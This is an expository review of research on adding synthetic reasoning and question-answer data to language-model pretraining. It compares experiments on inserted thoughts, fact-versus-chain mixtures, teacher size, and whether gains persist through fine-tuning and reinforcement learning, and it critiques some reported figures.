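The Microsoft group trained two eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The first model's data contained only educational and mathematical web pages. The second model's data contained the same kinds of pages with thoughts written by Qwen3-8B. The thoughts took up most of its token budget, leaving room for only about a third as many pages.

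| Test | Pages only | Pages with thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.2 | 50.1 |
| MATH | 9.1 | 21.8 |
| MMLU | 26.2 | 46.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| Average | 26.2 | 43.9 |

Some of the gain may come from better-formed answers. The prompts for every test except BoolQ called for worked steps, and the team marked unreadable answers as wrong. But after both models had the same fine-tuning on two billion tokens of worked solutions, the one trained with thoughts scored 82.4 on MATH-500 and the other scored 33.8. That much fine-tuning is enough to teach both models how to write out answers, so format can't explain most of the difference.

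A second experiment simulated a shortage of text. Both models had 10 billion tokens of web pages and a training budget of 40 billion tokens. The ordinary model went through the pages four times, and its scores flattened or rose slowly as it ran out of new text. The other model went through the pages once, with thoughts added, and kept improving, especially in mathematics. Explicit reasoning can therefore keep scores rising where repeated text does not, even without questions in the data.

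The teacher, Qwen3-8B, had already learned to reason from other data, so the student may have gained from that skill. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) used a teacher much closer to the student. Its method is called Reasoning CPT, for continual pretraining, which means further training of an existing base model. The student was Gemma2-9B, and the teacher was the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The teacher wrote the thoughts that might have led an author to each text, and the team placed those thoughts before the text.

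The team used 150,000 short scientific and mathematical texts (36.8 million tokens) and 150,000 passages from American court opinions (28.3 million tokens). Adding the thoughts more than doubled both token counts. For comparison, the team trained other copies of Gemma2-9B on the same texts without thoughts.

| Training | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.8 | 64.0 |
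| Court opinions | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| Court opinions with thoughts | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| Scientific texts | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Scientific texts with thoughts | 69.1 | 69.4 |

The thoughts added 1.4 points for court opinions and 1.8 for scientific texts. They still helped when the team compared models trained on the same number of tokens. The result for court opinions is especially useful because these texts don't share the layout or subject of a science test. Plain court opinions raised the science score by 2.2 points, and adding thoughts raised it by another 2.1.

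The test prompts also contained examples with thoughts, in a format that only the models trained with thoughts had been trained on. This could explain part of such small gains.

Loss on ordinary web pages avoids this problem because there is no answer to format. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to write reasoning that led from one part of a page to the next, and inserted it between the parts. The resulting model predicted new web pages as well as one trained on 1.80 times as much real text. A model trained with paraphrases of the same pages instead matched one trained on 1.48 times as much.

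The inserted reasoning also made the documents longer. When the team joined all the paraphrases of a page into one long document, the figure rose from 1.48 to 1.64, so length could account for about half the advantage of inserted reasoning over separate paraphrases.

### The same content in another layout

To isolate the effect of layout, a researcher would have to rearrange the training text without changing its content. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) came close in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*. They took a million mathematics problems with long solutions and split each solution wherever the writer seemed to change course, for instance at "Wait" or "Hmm". They marked each piece as an attempt and followed it with a short statement of its outcome. The problems, attempts and final answers stayed the same, but a larger model, Llama-70B-Instruct,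 wrote the outcome statements, so the content changed slightly.

The team fine-tuned each of two models on the original solutions and, separately, on the rearranged ones, then tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on the rearranged solutions raised the average score from 71.0 to 73.6 for Llama-Nemotron-8B (a relative gain of 3.66%) and from 63.6 to 68.7 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model (8.08%).

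Most of the Qwen gain comes from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems. The model solved six more problems on AIME and five more on AMC. Without these tests, its average rises by only 0.7 points. The Llama model's gain is steadier, at 2.0 points without the two tests.

In a control run with the Llama model, the team replaced every word of the outcomes with a meaningless symbol. The average score was 72.2, so almost half the gain remained. On the five larger tests, 1.8 of the 2.0 points remained, so the larger model's summaries contributed little there. Most of the benefit on those tests came from dividing the solutions into marked steps or from the extra tokens. Either way, the effect is small compared with that of adding reasoning to web pages.

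This experiment rearranged the answers but kept the questions, so it tested the question-and-answer (QA) layout less directly than Niklaus and colleagues did. In their runs with a one-billion-parameter rewriting model, the average score was 11.82 with ordinary pages alone, 13.14 when half the text was pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, and 14.58 when that half was varied QA pairs. Rewriting added about 1.3 points, and the QA layout added another 1.4.

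The format probably accounts for much of that second step, since the source pages and the teacher were the same. But the teacher may also have picked out different facts when it wrote questions, and the question-and-answer format resembles the tests. Pages rewritten as mathematics problems did even better, but that rewriting both added reasoning and shifted the subject towards mathematics.

### Questions about code and questions from web pages

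To test the effect of subject matter, Qin and colleagues compared QA pairs based on code repositories with pairs based on high-quality web pages during the last stage of daVinci-LLM's training. The code pairs substantially improved programming scores, while the web pairs mainly improved science scores. Neither transferred much to other subjects. The team published the results as a chart without exact figures, so it is hard to say how small the transfer was.

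The two sets helped with different tests, which suggests that the layout alone did not produce the gains. The code questions did not help with mathematics, which also requires a model to carry out a procedure in order, and this suggests that worked steps did not teach a general ability to reason. Qin and colleagues conclude that QA data can precisely steer a model's abilities but does not boost them across the board.

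The two sets probably differed in more than subject. An answer to a coding question is often a program, while an answer based on a web page may be a single fact, so the code set may have contained longer reasoning. The comparison shows that the choice of questions matters a great deal, but it doesn't rule out a smaller general benefit. Ishibashi and colleagues found such a benefit with court opinions, but the thoughts in their data described how an author might weigh a problem, and that habit may transfer more easily than the solution to a programming task.

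daVinci-LLM's QA data was mostly about science and mathematics, which helps explain why the model improved so much more on MATH than on other benchmarks. The main training run excluded the team's largest collection of QA pairs, 492 billion tokens based on general web pages.

### Single facts and chains of reasoning

Reasoning data can teach a model to combine facts, but it rarely covers every fact the model will need. Huang and colleagues studied how to divide training between single facts and reasoning chains. Suppose a model learns four facts about people:

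| Fact | Appears as a single fact | Appears in a reasoning chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's teacher is Ben | Yes | Yes |
| Ben's neighbour is Carla | Yes | Yes |
| Carla's boss is Ana | Yes | Yes |
| Carla's doctor is Dev | Yes | Never |

In one training chain, the model must name the neighbour of Ana's teacher, and the loss covers both steps, "Ben" and "Carla". In the test, it must name the doctor of the neighbour of Ana's teacher. The model has seen every fact it needs, but has never used the last one, that Carla's doctor is Dev, in a chain. To answer "Dev", it must have learned that fact in isolation and learned from other chains how to use one fact after another.

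The training loss combines the two kinds of examples:

loss = β · (loss on single facts) + (1 − β) · (average loss over the steps of a chain)

The weight β is between 0 and 1. At 1, the model learns all the facts but gets no practice in going beyond the first step. At 0, it practises chains but never learns who Carla's doctor is. The best value is in between, and it rises as the chains get longer.

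That result seems backwards, since longer problems would seem to need more practice with long problems. The proof, for a highly simplified model, shows why they don't. When there are many facts, the model's progress on facts missing from the chains is roughly proportional to

β · (1 − β) · [β + (1 − β) / (p · L)]

where L is the number of steps in a chain and p is the share of facts that appear in chains. The three factors correspond to three things the model must learn:

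- The first factor, β, is there because only the single-fact examples contain the missing facts.
- The second, 1 − β, is there because only the chains teach the model to look up a fact at a later step.
- The third measures how well the model knows the facts that do appear in chains. It needs these to make sense of the later steps. It learns them from single-fact examples and, early in training, from the first step of each chain.

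The loss is an average over all the steps, so the first step in a chain of L steps gets only 1/L of the weight, which is half in a two-step chain but an eighth in an eight-step chain. Longer chains therefore teach individual facts more weakly, and single-fact examples have to make up the difference. Huang and colleagues also give the more practical reason that long chains use more of a fixed training budget.

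If half the facts appear in chains, the best β is 0.50 for chains of two steps, 0.58 for four and 0.62 for eight. It never exceeds two-thirds, however long the chains are. When fewer facts appear in chains, the best β falls, because the chains repeat those facts often enough for the model to learn them well.

The theory assumes a single layer, a particular starting point and facts arranged in a regular pattern. The researchers found broadly the same trends in a more realistic one-layer model and in a language task with 32 people and 32 relationships. Mixtures of facts and chains did better than either alone, and four-step questions needed more single facts than two-step or three-step ones. In a few settings, several mixtures did about equally well, so the best was hard to identify.

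These experiments support the idea that reasoning data teaches something new, since a model can know every fact a problem needs and still fail to combine them until it has practised on chains of reasoning. The experiments also suggest that more worked problems can't make up for facts missing from the training data. A model that has never seen the speed of sound will get the thunder problem wrong however well it multiplies.

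### Worked solutions mixed with mathematical web pages

Huang and colleagues also trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of mathematics, mixing ordinary web pages with worked solutions generated with OpenMathInstruct-2, the method behind daVinci-LLM's largest QA set. They measured the loss on the solutions to GSM8K problems.

| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
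|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

The best share, 20%, is far below the 70% that worked best in daVinci-LLM's final stage, but repetition may explain the difference. The researchers had only 277 million tokens of worked solutions, so even a 20% share meant going through them about seven times, and a 100% share meant about 36 times. DaVinci-LLM made about four passes, drawing its trillion tokens of QA data from sets with about 242 billion tokens. The steep rise in loss at high shares is therefore mostly evidence about the risk of using small collections.

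In another set of runs, the researchers kept the total amount of worked solutions fixed and varied when they introduced them. Mixing them in from the start gave a loss of 1.744. Using only web pages for the first 60% of training and then adding the solutions at a higher share gave a worse loss of 1.853. Starting with a long period of raw text did not help, at least for these small models. daVinci-LLM's sudden rise may therefore partly reflect how long the team had held back its QA data. A model that received the same data earlier might have improved gradually, without a plateau.

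### How much the teacher matters

*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports only modest gains from a larger teacher when the teacher rewrites a document that already contains the knowledge. The paper expects the teacher's size to matter much more when the teacher has to produce new material from its own knowledge. *ChartVerse* (2026) supports this distinction with a task in which the teacher has to reason about charts and reach correct answers. The table compares smaller and larger teachers within each study, and the scores are not comparable between rows.

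| Teacher's task | Smaller teacher | Larger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Turn web pages into mathematics problems (Niklaus and colleagues) | 15.31 (1 billion parameters) | 14.76 (27 billion) |
| Rephrase web pages (*BeyondWeb*) | 47.3 (1 billion) | 49.2 (8 billion) |
| Write thoughts about web pages (Wang and colleagues, average of eight tests) | 41.0 (1.5 billion) | 38.5 (7 billion) |
| Reason about charts (*ChartVerse* (2026)) | Below 64.1, with 600,000 examples (30 billion) | 64.1, with 100,000 examples (235 billion) |

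*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a similar threshold for rewriting. A teacher with eight billion parameters produced better training data than one with three billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the one with eight billion. For pages rewritten as questions and answers, the two larger teachers did about equally well.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their smaller teacher's thoughts may have been easier for the student to learn from. A skilled model may leave out steps that a weaker one needs.

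DaVinci-LLM's QA data includes both kinds of teaching. For the questions based on science books, the teacher had to take every answer from the passage, so a smaller model might have done nearly as well. For the problems with known answers, the teacher had to find a correct solution itself. Its size matters more there, because a stronger teacher can solve harder problems.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

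A student model sometimes outperforms the model that generated its training data. Wang and colleagues continued training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pages with thoughts and then fine-tuned it. On nine of ten benchmarks, including AIME 2024 (57.5 against 53.2), it beat the model that had generated the thoughts.

The model trained on the thoughts also had help from its fine-tuning data, which came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the one that wrote the thoughts. A version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on the same data, but not trained on thoughts, beat the thought-writing model on five of the ten benchmarks. The thought-writing model had different fine-tuning, though, so the comparison isn't clean.

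Checking the teacher's answers is a clearer way for a student model to surpass its teacher. In *ChartVerse*, a student with 8 billion parameters outperformed its 30-billion-parameter teacher after the developers anchored the answers to known values and selected questions by how often models failed them. A teacher that solves a problem only one time in four can still provide a correct solution if someone discards the three failures, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher typically gives.

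A student model can outscore its teacher on one benchmark and still trail it on others. In a programming experiment in *Ask to Distill* (2026), a student wrote its own answers to synthetic questions and learned from its teacher's scoring of them. The student reached about 35% on one benchmark, just above the teacher's 33.7%. On two other sets of problems, it scored about 62% to the teacher's 65.6% and about 36% to the teacher's 41.0%.

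### Why copied gains are weak evidence about the frontier

DaVinci-LLM has about three billion parameters, and some of its training data came from a model with 235 billion. Its progress shows that a small model can quickly acquire some of a large model's abilities. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to get data from, so they can't count on equally large gains from the same method.

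Experiments with more evenly matched models give better evidence. Ishibashi and colleagues used a teacher of the same family and size as the student and got gains of 1.4 and 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues got a much larger average gain of 17.7 points with Qwen3-8B, but the two experiments used very different amounts of data and started from different points. In the Ishibashi experiment, the instruction-tuned teacher had also learned from data that the student, a base model, had not seen, so this was not pure self-improvement.

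Kim and colleagues think copying from a stronger model doesn't explain all of their gains. When they made the student model five times larger and kept the same teacher, synthetic data lowered the student's loss by more than it had for the smaller one, even though the gap between student and teacher had narrowed. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved on a test of factual knowledge by training on its own paraphrases. That test measured how well the model absorbed a small set of documents, not how well it solved harder problems.

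Niklaus and colleagues found that a student with 6.2 billion parameters learned almost as well from a teacher with one billion parameters as from one with 12 billion. But the student had trained on only 21 billion tokens, so a fully trained teacher could be stronger despite being much smaller.

For a leading model, the most promising substitute for a stronger teacher is a reliable way to check its own work. Checking works best in mathematics and programming, where it is often easier to check an answer than to find one. In subjects without reliable checks, a model that writes its own training data may repeat its mistakes, and the daVinci-LLM results give little evidence of how much it could still improve.

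## Whether the gain lasts through later training

Most people use language models only after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two stages that give a model more practice at solving problems. If question-answer (QA) data in pretraining only brings out an existing ability, these stages should close the gap between models pretrained with and without such data. If the data adds ability, the gap should remain or grow. In the most direct experiment so far, most of the gap remained. But the models that had reasoning data early also had far more of it in total, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the timing mattered.

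### Four models with different pretraining data

Akter and colleagues trained four models with eight billion parameters from scratch, each on one trillion tokens. The baseline model saw only a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, the team took 80% of the tokens from that corpus and 20%, or about 200 billion tokens, from reasoning data in question-and-answer form. They used two sets:

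- The broad set has 336 billion tokens on mathematics, code, science and general reasoning. Its quality varies, and its answers average about 550 tokens.
- The long-solution set has 1.2 million examples from strong teacher models, 71% of them in mathematics. Its answers average more than 10,000 tokens.

One model trained on the broad set, one on the long solutions and one on both. The team then fine-tuned these three models and the baseline on 4.8 million reasoning examples, and repeated this step with different fine-tuning sets. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned baseline and the fine-tuned version of the model trained on both the broad set and the long solutions.

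| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning on the long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 52.70 | 29.92 |
| Long solutions | 54.98 | 37.33 |
| Broad set | 64.09 | 46.70 |
| Both sets | 64.07 | 50.95 |

The averages in the last column are lower because the team switched to harder tests, such as the AIME competitions. After equal fine-tuning, the model with both sets still led the baseline by 21 points. After reinforcement learning, it scored 56.66 on another average of eight tests, compared with 37.92 for the baseline.

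The result for the broad set is the most relevant to daVinci-LLM, which got most of its QA data from the same NVIDIA collection. *OctoThinker* found that short solutions in mid-training brought no benefit after reinforcement learning, but here a model pretrained on mostly short solutions was still 16.8 points ahead of the baseline after fine-tuning.

The two models pretrained on the broad set tied before fine-tuning, but the one whose pretraining data also included the long solutions was 4.25 points ahead afterward. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect of high-quality data. A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning repeated solutions from this model's pretraining data.

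### What the reported gains measure

In the abstract of their paper at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Akter and colleagues report average gains of 19% from early reasoning data, 11% from diversity in pretraining and 15% from quality in fine-tuning. All three are percentage-point differences, and the table shows the corresponding scores.

| Reported gain | Scores compared | Difference in points | Relative increase |
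|---|---|---|---|
| 19%, early reasoning data | 56.66 and 37.92 | 18.7 | 49% |
| 11%, diversity in pretraining | 64.09 and 52.70 | 11.4 | 22% |
| 15%, quality in fine-tuning | 44.99 and 29.92 | 15.1 | 50% |

The project's web page mixes relative increases with differences in points. Akter and colleagues report a 16% gain there for the reasoning models straight after pretraining, which is a relative increase equal to a difference of 8.4 points.

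Two of the labels are also misleading. The 11-point gain is the broad set's advantage over no reasoning data. Its advantage over the narrower long-solution set was 9.1 points, and even that may not be due to diversity. To fill 200 billion tokens, the team would have had to go through the long solutions as many as 17 times, but they needed less than one pass through the broad set. Pretraining also used a window of 8,192 tokens, too short for the average long solution.

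The 15-point gain comes from comparing models with different pretraining but the same fine-tuning data, so it doesn't measure the quality of that data. The effect of the fine-tuning data shows in the three reasoning models' average, which was 44.99 after fine-tuning on the long solutions and 31.54 after fine-tuning on the broad set. Much of this 13.5-point difference may come from answer length. When the team fine-tuned the broad-set model only on the broad set's longest answers, those above 4,096 tokens, its average rose from 32.84 to 42.66.

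### How the gap changed from stage to stage

Akter and colleagues say the advantage widened at every stage of later training, but results are mixed on the four tests that appear at all three stages. The table shows how many points the model with both sets was ahead of the baseline.

| Test | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.4 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
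| MATH-500 | 25.0 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.0 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| MMLU | 3.8 | 21.4 | 31.8 |

In mathematics the lead shrank, as the elicitation explanation predicts, though partly because the leading model scored 93% on GSM8K and had little room to improve. Measured by the ratio of errors on MATH-500, the lead grew overall. The baseline made 1.6 times as many errors as the leading model after pretraining, 3.3 times as many after fine-tuning and 2.2 times as many after reinforcement learning.

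On MMLU, the lead grew mainly because the baseline's score fell from 61.7 to 52.1 and then to 41.1. The baseline is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge. The team changed its testing software after pretraining, which could explain some of the first drop but not the second. The baseline may have had trouble giving answers that the scoring program could read. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, also suggest this. Guessing would score about 25%, but after fine-tuning the baseline scored 15.9% and the long-solution model only 8.5%. Both models must often have failed to give a usable answer, so the gaps in science scores partly measure something other than scientific reasoning.

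Reinforcement learning didn't widen the overall gap either. The lead on the same eight tests fell from 20.8 to 18.7 points, as the baseline improved from 36.1 to 37.9 and the leading model stayed at about 57. On the two AIME competitions, the lead fell from 27.5 to 25.4 points. The paper reports a 39.32% improvement on AIME, but that figure is close to the leading model's average score of 39.6, not its lead.

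A lead of almost 19 points is still large. It fits the view that reasoning data in pretraining has a lasting effect, but not the stronger claim that the effect keeps growing.

### More fine-tuning for the baseline

To see whether the baseline could catch up, the team doubled its fine-tuning data. They report a rise of 7.39 points, but from a starting score of 26.62 that seems to be an average over several fine-tuning sets. With the long solutions alone, the baseline rose 4.09 points, from 29.92 to 34.01, and the project's web page gives this smaller figure.

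Even with twice the fine-tuning data, the baseline trailed every model that had seen reasoning data in pretraining. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that fine-tuning can't make up for a weak start. The 17-point gap that remained between the baseline and the model with both sets is good evidence for that claim. The comparison with the long-solution model is weak evidence, because doubling the data cut that gap by more than half, from 7.4 to 3.3 points, and the team didn't try a second doubling. Most of the remaining 3.3 points came from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the baseline trailed by 10 points. It was 2.5 points behind in mathematics and 0.7 points ahead in science.

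More fine-tuning data doesn't always help. When the team doubled the broad-set data used to fine-tune the broad-set model, its average score barely changed and its mathematics score fell from 28.4 to 23.5. A model that is behind therefore needs suitable data, as well as more of it, to catch up.

### What the comparison held equal

All four models had the same number of pretraining tokens and, in the main comparison, the same fine-tuning, but they had different amounts of reasoning data. The baseline's only reasoning data was the 4.8 million long solutions used in fine-tuning, or about 48 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per solution. The other models had about 200 billion more from pretraining. Even with its fine-tuning doubled, the baseline had less than half as much reasoning data as the other models, although it had more training in total.

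The experiment therefore compares a large amount of reasoning data with a small amount. To test timing, the team would have had to give both models the same 200 billion tokens, mixing them in from the start for one model and saving them until the end for the other, and then fine-tune both in the same way.

Huang and colleagues did hold the total fixed, and delaying the worked solutions made their small models worse. In the most extreme case, the final fifth of training consisted entirely of solutions, much like a separate fine-tuning stage. The loss on GSM8K solutions was then 2.41, compared with 1.74 when the training solutions were spread over the whole run. But that final fifth repeated a small collection many times and included no ordinary text, which could by itself have hurt the models. The team didn't fine-tune the models afterwards, so it is unknown whether the difference would have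 lasted.

### IBM's experiments with mid-training

Reinforcement learning might also make up for missing reasoning data. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested this at IBM Research with open base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. They mid-trained each model on about 27 billion tokens of web text, code, conversations, and worked problems in mathematics, code and science. They then ran reinforcement learning on most of the mid-trained models and, for comparison, directly on four of the base models.

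The table shows the share of correct answers on 200 problems from MATH-500, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Mid-training accounted for 58.6 points of Granite's 62.6-point gain. Granite's typical answer also grew from 120 tokens to 2,254, so some of the gain probably came from the model starting to write out its working. Nemotron-H got slightly worse with mid-training and then gained 21 points from reinforcement learning, so the split between the two stages varies a lot between models. The base scores also depend heavily on how the team ran the test. When it used all 500 problems and different settings, the Granite base model scored 26.1% and the Nemotron-H base model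 49.5%.

Reinforcement learning improved the base models much less without mid-training. Granite, LLaMA and Mistral stayed near zero on AIME throughout, while Nemotron-H made moderate progress. On the average of three mathematics tests, Granite ended about 37 points below its mid-trained version, which scored above 50 after reinforcement learning. This implies that reinforcement learning alone raised Granite from 9 to roughly 14 or 15.

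The comparison was somewhat unfair to the base models. The team tested the mid-trained Granite model on mathematics problems and kept for reinforcement learning those it solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A base model would rarely solve such problems, so reinforcement learning would have had little to reward. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this concern. In its controlled experiments with synthetic problems, reinforcement learning added real ability only when the problems were difficult but not out of reach and pretraining had left room to improve. Easier problems might have helped the base models more.

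Runwal and colleagues also found that mid-training changed about 90% of Granite's parameters by more than 1%, while reinforcement learning changed about 4% by that much. Reinforcement learning made changes of nearly the same size with or without mid-training, but the results were very different. Runwal and colleagues suggest that mid-training puts a model in a state that reinforcement learning can improve, but say the cause is unknown. The size of a change doesn't show whether the model learned something new or only a new way of answering.

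### The science comparison

IBM Research's own account of the study includes a comparison that is not in the paper. According to *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power*, models with science data in mid-training gained 17 to 28 more points on GPQA-Diamond than models fine-tuned on the same data. The paper compares models with and without science data in mid-training, all of which then went through reinforcement learning. After the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, Granite scored 52.86 with science in its mid-training and 35.52 without it.

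That is a difference of 17 points. The same comparison gives 11 points for LLaMA and 12 for Mistral-7B. The upper figure of 28 seems to be how much a larger Mistral model improved during reinforcement learning, which is a different quantity. IBM Research also writes that the full process left models 29 to 42 points ahead of models trained only with reinforcement learning, but in the paper those numbers are the range of the final average scores.

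The comparison still gives some evidence about timing. Adding science problems during reinforcement learning changed these three models' GPQA-Diamond scores by about two points at most, while adding science data during mid-training raised them by about 11 to 17 points. But the two stages used different science data in different amounts.

However, mid-training without science may have made it harder for Granite to improve at science later, which would make the benefit of including science look larger than it was. With reinforcement learning alone, Granite's base model finished only about five points behind the full process in science. That implies a score of around 46, compared with 35.5 after mid-training on mathematics and code alone. By contrast, the LLaMA and Mistral-7B base models' GPQA-Diamond scores fell during reinforcement learning.

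IBM's results are good evidence that reinforcement learning needs a suitable starting point, but weaker evidence that reasoning data has to come early. The developers had already finished pretraining these models when IBM added its 27 billion tokens, and the late addition worked very well. For one three-billion-parameter model, Runwal and colleagues even got a higher MATH-500 score by mid-training a later checkpoint (77.4) than an earlier one (65.9). The later checkpoint had also had more pretraining, so the timing may not explain the difference.

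### Strong reasoning from a thousand examples

The best evidence that a model can catch up late is the experiment behind Yang's argument that pretraining had already taught a model to reason. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had a Google model write out its reasoning for each. They removed questions with formatting errors and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long solutions. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on this set brought it to 15 correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2024 and raised its GPQA-Diamond score from 49.0% to 56.6%.

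Some further improvement needed no training. When the fine-tuned model was about to end its reasoning, the team prevented it from stopping and added the word "Wait", which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. With this method, it solved 17 of the AIME problems.

The choice of examples seemed to matter on AIME, where training on 1,000 random examples gave only 11 correct answers. It made little difference on MATH-500, where the random set scored 90.6% and the chosen set 93.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16 correct answers on AIME. Because AIME has so few problems, the team's 95% interval for the benefit of the full set runs from −13 to +20 points, so a sizeable benefit is still possible.

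Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, got similar results with 817 examples and the same generation of Qwen model, reaching 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH-500. An older Qwen model with the same number of parameters scored 34.4 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the same examples, which suggests that a few hundred examples were enough only for a model that had already learned a great deal.

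### What the model had already learned

Qwen's developers have not published its data mixture, so outsiders can only guess what was in it. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning data. Ye and colleagues point to the growth of mathematical text in pretraining generally. By their figures, Meta used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning in Llama 3, about twice the entire training data of Llama 2. The daVinci-LLM team suspects that Qwen's pretraining included a lot of QA data, and instruction tuning would have added more.

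If Qwen's pretraining data did include many worked solutions, the thousand-example result is consistent with a lasting benefit from early reasoning data, because the examples would have brought out an ability that similar data had helped to create. If the pretraining data included few worked solutions, ordinary text can build the ability by itself, and QA data in pretraining matters less.

The baseline model of Akter and colleagues had no added reasoning data in its pretraining. It received 4,800 times as many fine-tuning examples as the Qwen model but reached only 69.9% on MATH-500 and 8.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 92.6% and 50.0% for Qwen. Qwen has four times as many parameters, which surely helped. But the eight-billion-parameter model that had seen both reasoning sets in pretraining came close to Qwen, with 90.9% and 41.9%, so size is probably not the main reason the baseline scored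 so low.

The baseline also had only one trillion tokens of pretraining, a sixth of what daVinci-LLM had before its QA stage. A longer run on raw text might have prepared it better. The most useful check would be to pretrain a large model for a long time without QA data, then fine-tune it on the same thousand examples. If it improved as much as Qwen did, most of the gain from early QA data would look like elicitation.

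## Whether the gain grows with model size and with more questions

DaVinci-LLM has only three billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens of question-answer (QA) data drawn from a much smaller collection. A larger model might gain more or less from such data, and a longer training run would have to repeat old questions or find new ones. The most detailed public comparison of data mixtures suggests that the best of three mixtures for a small model can be the worst for a large one, but its developers measured only the small models and predicted the results for larger ones.

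### A ranking that may reverse

Before the main pretraining runs for *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team compared three candidate mixtures that combined the same kinds of data in different proportions. One had more web text, another more worked mathematics, and the third more fine-tuning-style data (instructions and responses written out as plain text). The scores in the table are averages over 13 benchmarks.

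| | Web-heavy | Maths-heavy | Fine-tuning-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of web data | 36.8% | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| Share of mathematical reasoning | 12.7% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| Share of fine-tuning-style data | 4.1% | 8.6% | 13.1% |
| Measured score, 1.5 billion parameters | 36.6 | between the other two | 40.5 |
| Predicted score, 3.6 billion parameters | 51.8 | between the other two | 49.6 |
| Predicted score, 7 billion parameters | 53.6 | 53.1 | 51.3 |
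| Predicted score, 31.2 billion parameters | 57.4 | 56.7 | 55.1 |

The fine-tuning-heavy mixture led at every checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, but the team predicted that it would come last at every larger size. They adopted the web-heavy mixture because they believed that fine-tuning-style and mathematical data give immediate gains that soon level off, while varied web text becomes more useful as a model's capacity grows.

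The team expected competition mathematics to be an exception at 31.2 billion parameters. It predicted that the web-heavy mixture would do best on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, including GSM8K, and that the maths-heavy mixture would do best on the other two, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. It also expected the fine-tuning-heavy mixture to come last on every benchmark except those two. DaVinci-LLM made its largest gain on the same kind of problem, so the prediction doesn't rule out a gain there for a larger model.

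The comparison also provides little evidence about training with no QA data, because both mixtures contain a lot of reasoning, planning and instruction material, most of it written by models. This material makes up about 45% of the web-heavy mixture and 62% of the fine-tuning-heavy one. Even the "web" category includes questions and answers that a model wrote from web pages.

### From losses to scores

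The K2 Team made its predictions in two steps. In the first, it trained 33 small models on each mixture, ranging from 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 360 million to 59 billion tokens. It measured their losses on several kinds of held-out text, fitted a formula relating each loss to model size and number of tokens, and used the formulas to estimate the losses of larger models trained on 20 trillion tokens.

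The second step converted losses into benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the team estimated the score from a weighted sum of the losses on ten sets of text, plus the model's loss on its own answers to the benchmark's questions. The team fitted these sums to models from earlier experiments, with up to seven billion parameters, then applied them to the losses from the first step.

The first step requires a long extrapolation, since the largest target has about 20 times as many parameters as any model used to fit the formulas and about 340 times as many training tokens. The second step may miss gains from practice with a test's format, which can raise a score without lowering the loss on ordinary text by much. The fine-tuning-heavy mixture provides the most such practice. The loss on the model's own answers may capture some of this effect, but if it misses the rest, the method underrates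 that mixture.

The predictions also don't show that model size causes the reversal. The web-heavy mixture's predicted lead over the fine-tuning-heavy one is 2.2 points at 3.6 billion parameters and 2.3 points at both larger sizes, but it should widen if size were the main cause. All three predictions assume 20 trillion tokens, so the length of training could matter more. The prediction method could also be responsible, and a simple check would be whether it gives the measured order at 1.5 billion parameters. There is no large run on the fine-tuning-heavy mixture to test the predictions against.

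Tests of similar methods give some reason to trust the approach for smaller extrapolations. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, fitted their formulas to models with up to seven billion parameters, then trained a model with 55 billion, about eight times as many, on the mixture they had predicted to be best. It scored up to 3% higher than models trained on mixtures chosen by earlier methods.

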